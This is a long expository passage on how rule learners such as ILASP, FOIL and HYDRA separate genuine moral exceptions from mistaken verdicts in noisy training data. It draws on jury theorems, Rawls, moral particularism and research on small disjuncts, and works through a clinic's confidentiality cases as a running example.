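A uniform penalty assumes that each case has one right verdict and that every recorded verdict has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If that chance is below one half, most verdicts on similar cases will tend to be right. The classic argument for trusting such majorities is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it for a choice between two answers, one of them correct. If each judge has the same probability of being correct, greater than 1/2 and independent of the other judges, then the probability that the majority is correct rises as the (odd) number of judges increases, and it approaches 1.

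With three judges, the majority is correct if all three are correct or exactly two are, which has the probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges are each independently right with probability p = 0.8, their majority is right with probability 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, which is better than a single judge. If p is 0.4, that probability falls to 0.352, and the majority does worse than a single judge.

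Independence is the weak point. Keeping the judges apart does not ensure it, because the same evidence, the same concepts or even a hot room can mislead all of them at once. Suppose that in a fifth of cases something misleads everybody, so that each judge has only a 0.2 chance of being correct, while in the other cases each has a 0.95 chance. The average is still 0.8, but the majority hardly improves on it:

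| Number of judges | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared bias in a fifth of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.1% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 80.2% |
| no limit | approaches 100% | approaches 80% |

With shared bias, eleven judges do slightly worse than three, because a larger group more reliably reaches the wrong answer in the misleading cases. *Jury Theorems* describes a version of the theorem that allows for shared causes, but it guarantees improvement only if the judges' chance of being correct is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. This example doesn't meet that condition, because the chance is 0.3 below one half in a fifth of cases and never exactly 0.3 above it.

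The reversed boxes are a shared cause of this kind. Collecting a hundred more forms with the same design would only add false verdicts that agree with each other. A shared education could do the same on a larger scale. If every doctor on a panel had learned that warning a victim always betrays the patient, they might all reach the same verdict for that bad reason.

A user can build the shared cause into the noise model by letting all verdicts from one form design be mistaken together. The two verdicts on patients abroad would then share a single penalty. But if a condition takes 3 bits, as before, the learner would still write the false exception unless the user thought that more than one form design in nine was faulty. *Jury Theorems* also describes a general tension between the theorem's two premises. As a model takes more shared circumstances into account, it becomes more plausible that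 the remaining errors are independent, but less plausible that judges are usually right in every one of those circumstances, because some circumstances will be misleading.

### Better judges and better conditions

A user who gives some verdicts higher penalties than others may be assuming that some judges are more reliable. If so, ignoring the difference can lead to more errors. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their majority is right only 79.2% of the time, so the clinic would do better to follow the best judge alone. The penalty formula for independent errors makes the best judge's penalty about 5.4 times as high as each of the others', so the best judge's verdict outweighs the other two combined.

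Nobody can count a judge's correct verdicts without already knowing which verdicts are correct. John Rawls offered a way round this in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), where he defines competent judges by traits that help people find things out in general. They have at least normal intelligence, know the relevant facts, weigh reasons with an open mind, try to allow for their own biases, and can imagine other people's interests as if these were their own. Rawls leaves their moral conclusions out of the definition because he wants to test principles against their judgments, and the test would be circular if accepting the principles were what made them competent.

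Rawls then selects the judgments that are most likely to be sound, which he calls *considered judgments*. They must meet several conditions:

- The judge risks nothing and gains nothing by the decision.
- The case involves an actual conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult.
- The judge has looked into the facts and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to be heard.
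- The judge feels certain.
- Competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases in the same way.
- The judge has not reached the decision by deliberately applying ethical principles.

These conditions would exclude many of the verdicts that ethical learners use. GenEth's driving dilemmas are hypothetical, so its verdicts on them would not qualify. The conditions would also exclude verdicts from a clinic whose ethicists worked systematically from a professional code, because a verdict derived from a principle is not independent evidence for that principle.

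The condition about other judges affects disputed verdicts most directly. If a third of competent judges decide one way, a third the opposite way and a third do not know, Rawls counts none of their judgments as considered. A learner that followed this rule would give disputed verdicts a penalty of zero. It would then treat neither side as mistaken, but it would also learn nothing from the cases where people may most need guidance. Rare exceptions might be discounted too, because few other judges will have seen a similar case.

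Considered judgments can still be mistaken. Rawls allows a well-tested principle to overturn a group of them if people who compare the two come to feel that the judgments are at fault. For example, people often blame others for traits they could not have changed, but withdraw the blame when somebody points out that it conflicts with a rule they accept. Rawls thinks it desirable, though not essential, to find out what caused the original judgment, such as a false belief or a bias. A verdict that a learner leaves uncovered is a natural candidate for this comparison, but nobody has made it yet. The learner left the verdict uncovered only because doing so gave a lower total score.

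People can also disagree about who is competent. *Jury Theorems* warns that any proxy for competence may mislead. For example, people without a university education may judge as well as people with one. A user who cannot tell which judges are better has good reason to weight them equally, even while believing that some are better.

### Does morality fit in a short program?

Penalizing longer rules makes literal sense if morality consists of a few short principles. Rawls also preferred fewer principles, other things being equal, and saw no benefit in having a separate one for each case. Supervenience doesn't guarantee that morality is this simple. Even if some description fits all and only the wrong acts, it might be an infinitely long list of complete situations.

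The British philosopher W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, believed in general moral principles, which he called *prima facie duties*. A duty such as gratitude always counts in favour of an act that fulfils it, but another duty may matter more in the circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Ross saw no use in trying to state exceptionless principles about what to do overall. A follower of Ross might say that a doctor still has a duty of confidentiality when a patient threatens a neighbour, but that the duty to prevent harm outweighs it. A complete definition of *wrong* would have to settle every conflict between duties, so it could be very long even if the list of duties were short, and ILASP penalises longer definitions.

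Jonathan Dancy, a leading *particularist*, goes further and doubts that a consideration must always count in the same direction. That a remark is funny is usually a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive. Philosophers call this view *holism* about reasons. If any feature can change the force of any other, a penalty for length may punish a learner for getting the details right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes the boldest version of particularism as the view that there are no defensible moral principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* identifies the frequency of exceptions as the main motivation for particularism, and adds that exceptions to exceptions are not unusual either.

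But holism alone does not require long rules. The correct rules for the clinic are holistic, since a threat justifies disclosure only if there is an identifiable victim, yet their length is just 6. *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2002) includes a similar example from Holton. Adding alkaline material improves a compost heap that is too acidic but harms one that is already alkaline. A finite set of principles can cover both cases if it mentions the state of the heap as well as the material. Holton concludes that particularists also need to show that there are infinitely many relevant considerations.

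John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) uses default logic, which formalises rules with exceptions, to explain how reasons work, and applies the result to Dancy's argument. In this logic, one consideration can outweigh another or cancel its force, and a finite set of rules can describe both. In the disclosure cases, consent plausibly cancels the reason for secrecy, while a threat to a victim outweighs it. The clinic's program uses `not` for both, so it cannot show whether a doctor who warns the victim still owes the patient something, such as an explanation.

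### Principles that carry their own exceptions

Particularists use what Holton calls the *supersession argument* to show that the relevant considerations never run out. For any principle and description of a case, we can think of a further feature that would reverse the verdict. If we amend the principle to allow for that feature, we can think of another that would reverse the new verdict. If this is right, no finite set of finite principles can give every correct verdict.

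Holton accepts this conclusion but thinks that each correct verdict might still follow from some finite set of true principles. In Cullity and Holton, he makes a comparison with arithmetic, where Kurt Gödel showed that no finite set of axioms yields all the truths, although any given truth follows from some such set. If Holton is right, the clinic could justify every correct verdict on file by stating principles, but no program would ever be final, because new kinds of case would require new rules.

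Holton also has to explain how a principle can support a verdict when a further fact could overturn it. As *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes it, he reads each principle as containing a clause such as "and that's it", meaning that no other principle supersedes this one given the facts. The condition `not ab` works similarly in a logic program. But somebody has to assert Holton's clause and may be wrong, whereas negation as failure supplies the condition automatically.

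Mark Lance and Margaret Little hedge their principles differently, holding that lying is wrong under normal or privileged conditions. These conditions may fail because a murderer is at the door asking for information, or because everyone is playing a game in which deception is part of the fun. In the game, the principle against lying has no point, rather than being outweighed. "Normal" also need not mean "frequent". Ravi Thakral compares moral principles to statements such as "mosquitos carry West Nile virus", which people accept even though most mosquitoes don't carry it. Vayrynen (2004) likewise argues in *Particularism and Default Reasons* that how widely a default holds depends on how the world happens to be.

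This is a problem for learners that count cases to decide which is the rule and which is the exception. Suppose most of the patients at a clinic had threatened an identifiable person. A learner that had to define *permissible* might start with "disclosures are permissible" and treat ordinary confidences as abnormal. It could classify every case correctly and still mislead its readers about which disclosures need a special justification.

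The length measure cannot always tell a hedged principle from an exceptionless one either. These two rules give the same verdicts as the default with its exception for threats:

```
wrong :- not consent, not threat.
wrong :- not consent, not victim.
```

Both versions have length 6, so ILASP does not favour either. With k exceptions, each combining two new features, the default version has length 3 + 3k, while a program without a predicate such as `ab` needs 2ᵏ rules of length k + 2. For two exceptions the lengths are 9 and 16, and for three they are 12 and 40. With two or more exceptions, a learner that penalises length will therefore choose the default version, whether or not its user agrees with Lance and Little about why lying is wrong.

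Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend a position closer to what a length penalty requires. They accept that reasons may be holistic, but argue that people could not acquire moral knowledge unless a finite number of considerations affected one another in regular ways. Critics reply that we gain knowledge in other areas without relying on principles. Even a finite set of principles may be too long to be worth adopting under a length penalty.

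Particularists can still use a learner if they give its output less authority. Kuusela argues in *A Particularist Account of Moral Principles* that principles people derive from individual cases can create general presumptions. On this view, the clinic could treat a learned rule as a reason to expect a certain verdict and have a person check whether the next case is different.

### Several judges, several standards

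A learner could estimate a separate error rate for each judge or learn separate rules for each judge. The two approaches may use the same verdicts but differ in how they account for disagreement. Suppose two judges review the three disclosures that involved a threat and a victim, and one finds all three permissible while the other finds all three wrong. If the model has separate error rates but one right answer, one of the judges has made three mistakes, whereas if it has separate rules, neither judge may have made any.

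Moral *relativists*, who think moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a society or a person, could accept separate rules for different societies or people. They can still call a verdict mistaken, for instance when a judge misapplies the standards of her own society. They would object to pooling verdicts from societies with different standards, because the learner might count the smaller society's correct verdicts as errors.

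Anderson and Anderson reject relativism because ethicists agree about the relevant features and the right action in many dilemmas. A relativist can explain this agreement by saying that those ethicists share the same standards, so it does not refute relativism. Both sides still have a practical reason to use one set of rules where ethicists agree.

Rawls's method raises the same issue. Hare accused it of subjectivism, and Peter Singer accused it of relativism. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, replies that objectivity requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles, and that any such procedure must appeal to moral consensus at some point. But O'Neil concedes that conflicting sets of judgments could be equally valid for different societies.

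Constructivists think that moral truths result from some human procedure, such as an agreement that people would reach under fair conditions. Whether a constructivist can accept the single-answer model depends on when the procedure takes place. According to *Jury Theorems*, later votes can be right or wrong about a truth that a society has already constructed. But if the vote itself creates the truth, the majority is right by definition, whatever its size. There is then no independent truth for Condorcet's theorem to apply to, and dissenting verdicts are not evidence of error.

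A *pluralist* may think that confidentiality and safety are both genuine values, and that in some cases neither clearly matters more. Two opposite verdicts on such a case could both be reasonable. Answer set programming can represent this, because one program may have an answer set in which the disclosure is wrong and another in which it is permissible. But unrestricted pluralism is too easy to satisfy. ILASP counts a positive example as covered if at least one answer set agrees with it. If the hypothesis space allowed them, these rules would therefore cover all 200 verdicts:

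```
wrong :- not permissible.
permissible :- not wrong.
```

Their length is only 4, so they would beat every hypothesis in the earlier comparison, but they give a doctor no guidance about any disclosure. A pluralist who wants useful rules has to specify which cases are open to more than one answer.

### Can an expressivist call a verdict mistaken?

*Expressivists* hold that moral judgments express attitudes or plans and do not describe moral facts. They can recognise errors without comparing verdicts to moral facts, because a verdict can be recorded wrongly or rest on a false belief, such as the belief that a patient refused consent when she gave it.

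They can also criticise a judge for inconsistency. *Supervenience in Ethics* distinguishes claims about moral properties from claims about how people should judge. One claim about how people should judge is that it is a mistake to treat two cases as morally different while believing them identical in every other respect. Someone can accept this without believing in moral properties.

Three philosophers in this tradition have explained why it would be a mistake. Hare argues that moral language is for teaching standards, and that people can learn a standard only if it follows a recognisable pattern. Simon Blackburn argues that moral attitudes must guide decisions, and Allan Gibbard derives the requirement from the need for consistent plans. Critics answer that these practical needs require consistency only across situations much like our own, whereas supervenience is supposed to hold in every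 possible world. This objection matters less for a clinic, because all its cases come from the actual world.

Blackburn also used supervenience to challenge moral realism. As *Supervenience in Ethics* reconstructs the argument, the meanings of our words do not settle whether acts with a given natural description are right, so we can conceive of a world where they are right and a world where they are not. But we cannot conceive of a world where some of these acts are right and others are not, and Blackburn thinks realists struggle to explain why. An ordinary rule learner shows the same pattern. Its hypothesis space may contain one program that makes acts with a certain description wrong and another that makes them permissible, but no program with a single answer set can do both. The learner has this restriction because of the form its designers chose for the rules. Realists can reply, for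 example, that moral properties are natural properties and the pattern only reflects our ignorance of which ones.

In his *quasi-realism*, Blackburn starts from attitudes and tries to justify talk of moral truth and objectivity. On his view, calling a verdict mistaken is itself a moral judgment. The speaker rejects the verdict, and may also think the judge would give it up with more information, more sympathy or more consistent attitudes. People can also think that some of their own verdicts are mistaken, since they can expect such improvements to change some of their attitudes without knowing which. An expressivist can therefore assume that 1% of verdicts are mistaken and mean that the judges would abandon about 1% of them if they improved in these ways.

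It is less clear what an expressivist can say about a verdict that its judge would keep through every change she would count as an improvement. A realist can say that the verdict may still be false. An expressivist can reject such a verdict when it is somebody else's, but has more trouble explaining what it would mean to doubt her own. Jamie Dreier argues that even if expressivists can explain why our judgments should be consistent, quasi-realists who talk about moral properties must also explain why those properties supervene. Neither problem prevents a clinic from estimating how many verdicts its judges would withdraw.

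### What the code commits its user to

A user who acts on a program's answers is responsible for them, whatever the user thinks of its assumptions. If a clinic adopts the strict learner's rules, its doctors may disclose the secrets of patients abroad, even if the clinic considers the no-noise assumption only a convenience. A program that gives one verdict per case commits its user to treating one answer as correct in practice, but not to a theory of what makes it correct. Realists, constructivists and expressivists could all use the same penalty if they agreed on how often judges make mistakes.

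This defence is harder to make for weights. When judges disagree, the rules will tend to follow those with the higher penalties, even though a user may describe unequal penalties as a technical setting. The other judges can reasonably ask why their verdicts count for less.

A length penalty is the easiest to defend as a convenience, because it helps prevent overfitting. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 hypotheses. A hypothesis that is wrong about 10% of cases has a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 38,000, of fitting 100 correct verdicts on randomly chosen cases. Even if all 1,024 hypotheses were that inaccurate, the chance that at least one would fit is at most about 3%. Twenty bits can distinguish more than a million hypotheses, so the same calculation gives no guarantee.

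This argument doesn't require moral truth to be simple. If the correct rules are long, short ones will probably leave many verdicts uncovered, and the user will see that something is missing. But the argument depends on the verdicts being correct, so it doesn't protect against a short exception that fits a faulty form.

This kind of caution should also give way to evidence. At a penalty of 1, ILASP discarded the exception for threats, but two more correct verdicts of the same kind would make the exception worth adding to the clinic's bare rule. If the user instead set a fixed limit of 5 on the length of a hypothesis, ILASP could not learn the correct rules however many cases supported them. Such a limit is hard to justify as caution alone, but it makes sense if the user needs rules short enough for people to read or for the learner to search.

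The models compare as follows:

| Noise model | Assumption about moral truth | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | Every verdict is right, and the recorded features explain every moral difference | Writes an exception for a mistaken verdict |
| Random, independent errors at one rate | Each case has one right answer, which judges usually find | Turns a shared bias or a faulty form into a rule |
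| Unequal weights | Some judges or conditions of judgment come closer to the right answer | Adopts the blind spots of the favoured judges |
| Charge for length | A few short principles capture morality; as mere caution, no such assumption | Drops a rare or complicated exception and keeps a short false one |
| Separate error rate for each judge | Each case has one right answer, which some judges miss more often than others | Treats principled dissent as unreliability |
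| Separate rules for each judge or society | There is no single standard that every verdict must match | Treats a mistake as a difference in standards |

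## How many cases it takes to tell an exception from an error

A genuine exception should follow a pattern, which random mistakes seldom do. The oldest ILP test for telling the two apart therefore checks whether a rule can describe the deviant verdicts more briefly than a list of the cases could. If so, the learner keeps the rule as an exception. Otherwise it treats the verdicts as errors.

### Describing the deviant verdicts briefly

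Ashwin Srinivasan, Stephen Muggleton and Michael Bain proposed this test in a 1992 workshop paper, *Distinguishing Exceptions from Noise in Non-Monotonic Learning*. In *Compression, Significance, and Accuracy* (1992), the same three researchers described how to measure brevity. They imagine a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads one tape and writes another. The input tape holds the hypothesis and the proofs that derive the examples from it, and the output tape holds the examples. The hypothesis compresses the data if the input is shorter than the output. Where the hypothesis gives the wrong answer, the input also needs a code to correct it, so verdicts the hypothesis doesn't cover make the input longer.

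In three domains, this measure identified a larger number of significant rules than other significance tests did. It also reliably classed as incompressible the noise that Muggleton and colleagues had added.

Both exceptions in the running example pass a test of this kind, because each rule is shorter than the list of cases it replaces. Identifying three of the 100 disclosures without consent takes about 17.3 bits, which is log₂ of the number of ways to choose three cases from 100, and identifying two takes about 12.3. At 3 bits per condition or conclusion, as before, the exception for a threat to an identifiable victim takes 12 bits and the exception for patients abroad takes 3. The false exception, for patients abroad, therefore saves about 9.3 bits, while the genuine one saves about 5.3.

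The result depends on the vocabulary as well as the verdicts. If the background knowledge already defined a serious threat to an identifiable victim as a single feature, `duty_to_warn`, the genuine exception would need only one condition and would be about as short as the false one. Muggleton and colleagues wanted a measure that accounted for background knowledge, because the tests carried over to ILP from simpler learners did not.

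Chess experiments show that random errors are very hard to describe briefly. The task was again to recognise illegal positions with two kings and a white rook. For example, a position is illegal if the black king is in check when it is white's turn, according to Imperial College London's *Learning rules from chess databases*. Ali and Pazzani (1992), in *HYDRA*, gave each training label a 20% chance of being randomly reassigned and tested the learned rules on correctly labelled positions.

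| Training labels | Examples | Rules FOIL learned | Accuracy on new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 200 | 7.3 | 99.1% |
| 20% noise | 160 | 21.1 | 83.7% |
| 20% noise | 320 | 38.7 | 82.4% |
| 20% noise | 480 | 54.3 | 83.1% |

With noisy labels, FOIL kept adding rules as it was given more examples, but its accuracy did not improve. The extra rules fitted errors that had nothing in common, so those rules did not help with new positions.

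### The chance that errors imitate an exception

Two of the 100 disclosures without consent have mistaken verdicts, a rate of 2%. If mistakes were independent, the chance that every verdict in a given group of n cases is mistaken would be 0.02ⁿ. That is 1 in 2,500 for two cases and 1 in 125,000 for three.

A single deviant verdict is almost no evidence of a genuine exception. Each verdict has a 2% chance of being mistaken, so the chance of at least one mistake among 100 verdicts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Somebody who looks for a deviant verdict will therefore usually find one, and almost any case has some feature that could pass for a reason for an exception.

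None of these figures is the probability that an exception is genuine, which also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. If the exception is genuine, the verdicts in the group deviate because they are accurate, which has probability (1 − e)ⁿ at an error rate of e. If there is no exception, they deviate because they are all mistaken, which has probability eⁿ. The group therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the exception by

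((1 − e)/e)ⁿ

Each case multiplies the odds by 49 when the error rate is 2%, but only by 9 when it is 10%. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the exceptions the learner could write is genuine. The probability that a particular exception is genuine then rises as follows:

| Cases in the group, all deviant | 2% error rate | 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 71% | 8% |
| 3 | 99% | 42% |
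| 4 | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Three cases are enough to tell an exception from an error only if the judges are careful. Any verdict in the group that follows the general rule cancels one that deviates from it. If a fourth patient threatened an identifiable victim and the judges found disclosure wrong in that case, the evidence for the exception would be only as strong as it was with two cases. At a 2% error rate, the probability that the exception is genuine would drop from 99% to 71%.

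### What a search does to the odds

The figures of 0.0004 and 0.000008 apply to a group that somebody chose before seeing the verdicts, but a learner searches for any group whose verdicts all deviate. Suppose the clinic's forms had more boxes, and 500 combinations of features each picked out two disclosures. The chance that both verdicts in at least one pair are errors could be as high as 500 × 0.0004, or 20%. For 500 groups of three, the chance is at most 0.4%, but that limit rises to 50% if the error rate is 10%.

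Five hundred combinations is not many for a learner to try. Twenty yes-or-no features make 190 pairs, and each pair gives four combinations because either feature can be present or absent, for a total of 760 combinations of two conditions.

Measuring rules in bits makes much the same correction automatically. Picking one of 500 equally likely combinations takes about 9 bits. A coincidence with a probability of 0.0004 provides log₂ 2,500, or 11.3 bits, of evidence, which leaves 2.3 bits after subtracting the 9 for the search. That corresponds to a probability of about 20%, the same as before. The fixed penalty of 1 per condition in ILASP and MaxSynth makes no such adjustment.

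People search too, and their searches are harder to count. When an ethicist resolves a contradiction by adding a duty to keep passengers calm, the proper correction would cover every feature the ethicist would have accepted as a reason, and nobody can list those. New cases avoid this problem if the ethicist names the feature first, because they then test only that feature and the simple figures apply again.

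The clinic's own search covers only 26 combinations of features. Among disclosures without consent, a rule can require each of the other three features to be present, require it to be absent, or leave it out, which gives 26 combinations that mention at least one feature. If errors are independent, the chance that any combination with two or more cases consists entirely of errors is at most 26 × 0.0004, or about 1%. For combinations with three or more cases, the chance is at most about 0.02%. By this standard, the exceptions for patients abroad and for threats both look real.

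### Errors that arrive together

The false exception passes because one faulty form produced both errors, so the chance of the second was nowhere near 2% once the first had occurred. Allowing for even a small chance of such a fault changes the calculation completely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the form for a given group has its answer boxes reversed. Without any exception, the probability that all n verdicts deviate is then

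0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02ⁿ

This is about 0.0104 for two cases and 0.01001 for three, and it never falls below 0.01. If one exception in 1,000 is genuine, as before, no number of cases from that form can raise the probability that the exception is genuine above about 9%.

Cases recorded on a second, separately designed form would help far more than extra cases on the first. If each form has a 1% chance of being reversed and the faults are independent, the chance that both are reversed is 1 in 10,000. Several deviant verdicts on each form would then make the exception about 91% probable. The number of independent sources therefore matters more than the number of verdicts, and three verdicts from three clinics may be better evidence than 30 from one.

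In the running example, the ordinary form recorded the three genuine exceptions, but it also recorded 95 disclosures as wrong. Reversed boxes would have changed those 95 verdicts too, so they cannot explain the three exceptions. The form for patients abroad recorded only the two deviant verdicts, so it has no other verdicts that could rule out a reversal. Somebody who knew how the clinic collected its verdicts could see this, but the learner has no information about forms. The comparison also does not rule out every shared cause of error, since one judge might have handled all the cases with a threat and a victim and misread the clinic's policy each time.

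### Two explanations for the same file

Behind these calculations lies a limit that no learner can escape:

1. Take a general rule and a group of cases that it classifies as wrong, such as disclosures without consent about patients abroad.
2. Suppose the group is a genuine exception and every verdict is accurate. The file then contains "permissible" for every case in the group and agrees with the general rule everywhere else.
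3. Suppose instead that there is no exception, but that every verdict in the group is mistaken and every other verdict is accurate. The file is identical, entry for entry.
4. A learner works only from the file, its background knowledge, its hypothesis space and its settings. If these are the same, it has no basis for returning different rules, so whatever it says about the group is wrong under one of the two suppositions.

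More cases do not help if they arise in the same way, because they would look the same whether the exception is genuine or the cases are mislabelled. Allowing for occasional random errors does not help either. If 98% of the verdicts in the group are "permissible", there may be a genuine exception that the judges missed 2% of the time, or there may be no exception and the judges were wrong 98% of the time.

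The second story needs errors that affect every case in one group and none outside it, but such errors can have a simple explanation. "The boxes on the form for patients abroad were reversed" is about as short as the rule "doctors may disclose the secrets of patients abroad", so a preference for simple explanations gives little reason to choose between them. A better reason to doubt the second story would be that errors of this kind are less common than genuine exceptions. That may be true of a particular clinic, but it is a claim about how the clinic produces verdicts, and we cannot confirm it from the verdicts alone.

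Some such assumption has to come from outside the data. Condorcet's conditions, that judges err independently and are usually right, would be enough if they held for every kind of case. The assumption can also be moral, such as the view that a patient's location is irrelevant to confidentiality. Medical codes and statutes also provide outside support for the exception for threats.

### Rules that rest on a few cases

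Learners produce many rules that each rest on only a few cases, and these rules are often wrong. Holte, Acker and Porter drew attention to the problem in 1989. Researchers call such a rule a *small disjunct*, because a set of rules is a series of alternatives joined by "or". A rule's size is the number of training examples it classifies correctly. A learner that defines *permissible* would represent both of the clinic's exceptions as small disjuncts, one of size three and one of size two.

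Weiss and Hirsh (1998), in *The Problem with Noise and Small Disjuncts*, distinguish true exceptions, which are defined by the correct rules, from small disjuncts, which are defined by the rules a program learned. Researchers can count true exceptions only where they know the correct rules. Weiss knew them in 1995 because the data were artificial. For real data, Weiss and Hirsh could measure only the small disjuncts.

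Weiss and Hirsh trained C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 200 positions from another chess endgame. Each path through a tree acts as a rule. Rules that got at most 40 test positions right applied to 5% of positions but accounted for half of all errors, and they were wrong half the time. When Weiss and Hirsh randomly changed 10% of the labels, rules that got at most 100 test positions right applied to three times as many positions as before, because the random errors had broken up large rules and created small ones.

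Forbidding C4.5 to create a branch for fewer than 20 examples reduced its overall error rate when labels were noisy, but increased it when they were all correct. This agrees with the calculation above, in which the number of cases a rule needs depends on how often labels are wrong.

The problem is common, but its severity varies between datasets. Weiss and Hirsh analysed 30 datasets in *A Quantitative Study of Small Disjuncts*. On the Vote dataset, C4.5 learned 50 rules, 45 of which correctly classified fewer than ten training examples each. Rules that correctly classified four or fewer training examples accounted for 73% of the errors on new examples but only 5.1% of the correct answers. On some other datasets, errors were barely concentrated in such rules.

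Weiss, in *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, confirmed the pattern with Ripper, a program that learns rules directly. With both programs, errors were heavily concentrated in small rules whenever the overall error rate was below 12%. Rules learned from a case base like the clinic's, where one general rule decides nearly every case, probably have an error rate that low. High overall accuracy would then be little evidence that the exceptions are right.

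### Pruning and weighting small rules

The usual remedy is pruning, which removes conditions or whole rules that seem to have too little support. On the Vote dataset, pruning cut the number of rules of size below ten from 45 to seven and the error rate from 6.9% to 5.3%. Across 30 datasets, Weiss and Hirsh found that it reduced the average error rate only from 18.4% to 17.5%. It tended to raise the error rate on datasets where errors were not concentrated in small rules.

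One common method, reduced-error pruning, learns rules from part of the data and deletes whatever does not improve accuracy on the rest. Ali and Pazzani note that it assumes errors in the two parts are uncorrelated. They also found that when data are few and clean, the method can delete good rules because the second part happens to contain no relevant case.

Both weaknesses would matter at the clinic. Suppose a learner sets aside a random third of the file for pruning and keeps an exception only if both that third and the rest contain at least one case of it. The genuine exception, with three cases, is kept about 67% of the time, and the false one, with two, about 44%. The difference comes entirely from the number of cases. If the faulty form had produced 20 verdicts, the false exception would almost always be kept, because the held-out cases would contain the same mistake.

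For the same reason, accuracy on held-out verdicts can be misleading. Weiss and Hirsh observed in 1998 that if systematic errors also affect the test cases, a learner may score better when the errors stay in its training data, because it gets credit for predicting them.

Ali and Pazzani's own system, HYDRA, keeps small rules but trusts them less. It learns rules for each answer and gives every rule a weight:

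weight = [(p + 1)/(p₀ + 2)] / [(n + 1)/(n₀ + 2)]

Here p and n are the numbers of positive and negative examples the rule covers, and p₀ and n₀ are the totals in the training data. When rules disagree about a new case, HYDRA uses the one with the greatest weight, after allowing for how common each answer is. In the chess task with 20% noise, HYDRA reached 95.6% accuracy from 480 examples, compared with FOIL's 83.1%, and the number of rules it learned did not grow as FOIL's did.

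If HYDRA had to define *permissible* for the clinic, it would give the rule that disclosure with consent is permissible a weight of about 92, the genuine exception 3.6 and the false one 2.7. The low weights reflect how little support either exception has, but they can't be used to tell which one is mistaken, because the formula uses only counts. The results on noise also come from labels that the experimenters changed at random, both in Ali and Pazzani's chess tests and in Weiss and Hirsh's work. Danyluk and Provost (1993), in *Small Disjuncts in Action*, came closer to the clinic's problem because they suspected systematic errors in their telephone data.

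### Rare images and wrong labels

Recent work on separating rare examples from mislabelled ones mostly concerns image classifiers. Their training data are often *long-tailed*, with many images in a few classes and few images in many others. Methods for such data commonly give rare classes more weight or show their images to the model more often. *CARE* (2026) points out that these methods typically assume the labels are correct. When some labels are wrong, giving a rare class more weight also increases the influence of its mislabelled images.

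Several methods try to find the wrong labels first. *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) describes one, RoLT, that measures how far each example lies from the centre of its class. Another, HAR, restrains the model more strongly where examples are sparse and its predictions are uncertain. Either could make a genuine ethical exception harder to learn. Most of the permissible disclosures in the clinic's file had the patient's consent, so one that was permissible because of a threat would presumably lie far from the centre of its class and in a sparse region.

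An older approach, the small-loss method, treats the examples that a model fits well as correctly labelled and the rest as possibly mislabelled. *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* (2026) describes a refinement, CNLCU, that also accepts some badly fitted examples as clean, which makes rare cases more likely to be kept. But the paper concludes that this and similar methods fall short when noise is heavy, because wrong labels then make it harder to tell mislabelled examples from examples of rare classes.

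How well a detector works also depends on the kind of error. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) compared detectors that had no information about which labels were wrong. One method performed consistently well, but none was best in every setting. Results varied with the type of noise, the number of classes, the model and the length of training. Good results on randomly flipped labels are therefore weak evidence that a detector would detect a reversed form.

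*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) tracks the entropy, or uncertainty, of a model's predictions during training. Entropy falls steadily for most correctly labelled images and stays high for mislabelled ones, but it cannot reliably separate mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones that are hard to learn. The proposed method therefore also tracks whether the prediction matches the given label. For easy images it matches throughout training, for hard but correctly labelled ones it matches some of the time, and for mislabelled ones it mostly continues to differ.

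On the clinic's file, this signal might be misleading. A model that first learned the general rule would predict "wrong" for the three genuine exceptions until it learned the combination of a threat and a victim, so for much of the training their labels could look mistaken. The two cases of patients abroad differ from ordinary cases in a single feature, which the model might learn sooner. Its predictions would then agree with the mistaken verdicts.

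## Reviewing the verdicts that the learner rejects or singles out

A reviewer cannot tell from the recorded verdicts alone whether a deviant verdict is an exception or an error, so somebody has to go back to the cases and to the people who judged them. The review should allow for a third outcome, a *disputed verdict*, on which competent judges still disagree after the review. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks and leave anything that could influence a judge's answer until later.

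| Step | Suggests an exception | Suggests an error | Suggests a lasting dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the record | Verdict and facts match the original notes | Somebody copied the verdict or a fact wrongly | The notes already mention disagreement |
| Ask the judge again, hiding the first answer | Same verdict | Opposite verdict, every time | Answer varies from one sitting to the next |
| Ask for a reason | A reason that also applies to other cases | No reason, or one that does not fit the case | Judges accept the same facts but weigh them differently |
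| Look for a missing feature | An unrecorded fact explains the verdict | No relevant difference from ordinary cases | Judges disagree about whether the difference matters |
| Change one feature at a time | Verdict changes with the feature | Verdict follows the general rule with or without the feature | The same change sways some judges and not others |
| Ask other judges | They reach the same verdict independently | They reach the opposite verdict and the first judge withdraws | They remain split after hearing each other's reasons |

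Any of these results can mislead, so a reviewer should rarely stop after one step.

### Drawing up the list

A reviewer needs to check both the verdicts that the learned rules leave uncovered and the verdicts that the rules cover only because of an exception. To find the second kind, the reviewer can delete each exception in turn and see which verdicts the remaining rules get wrong.

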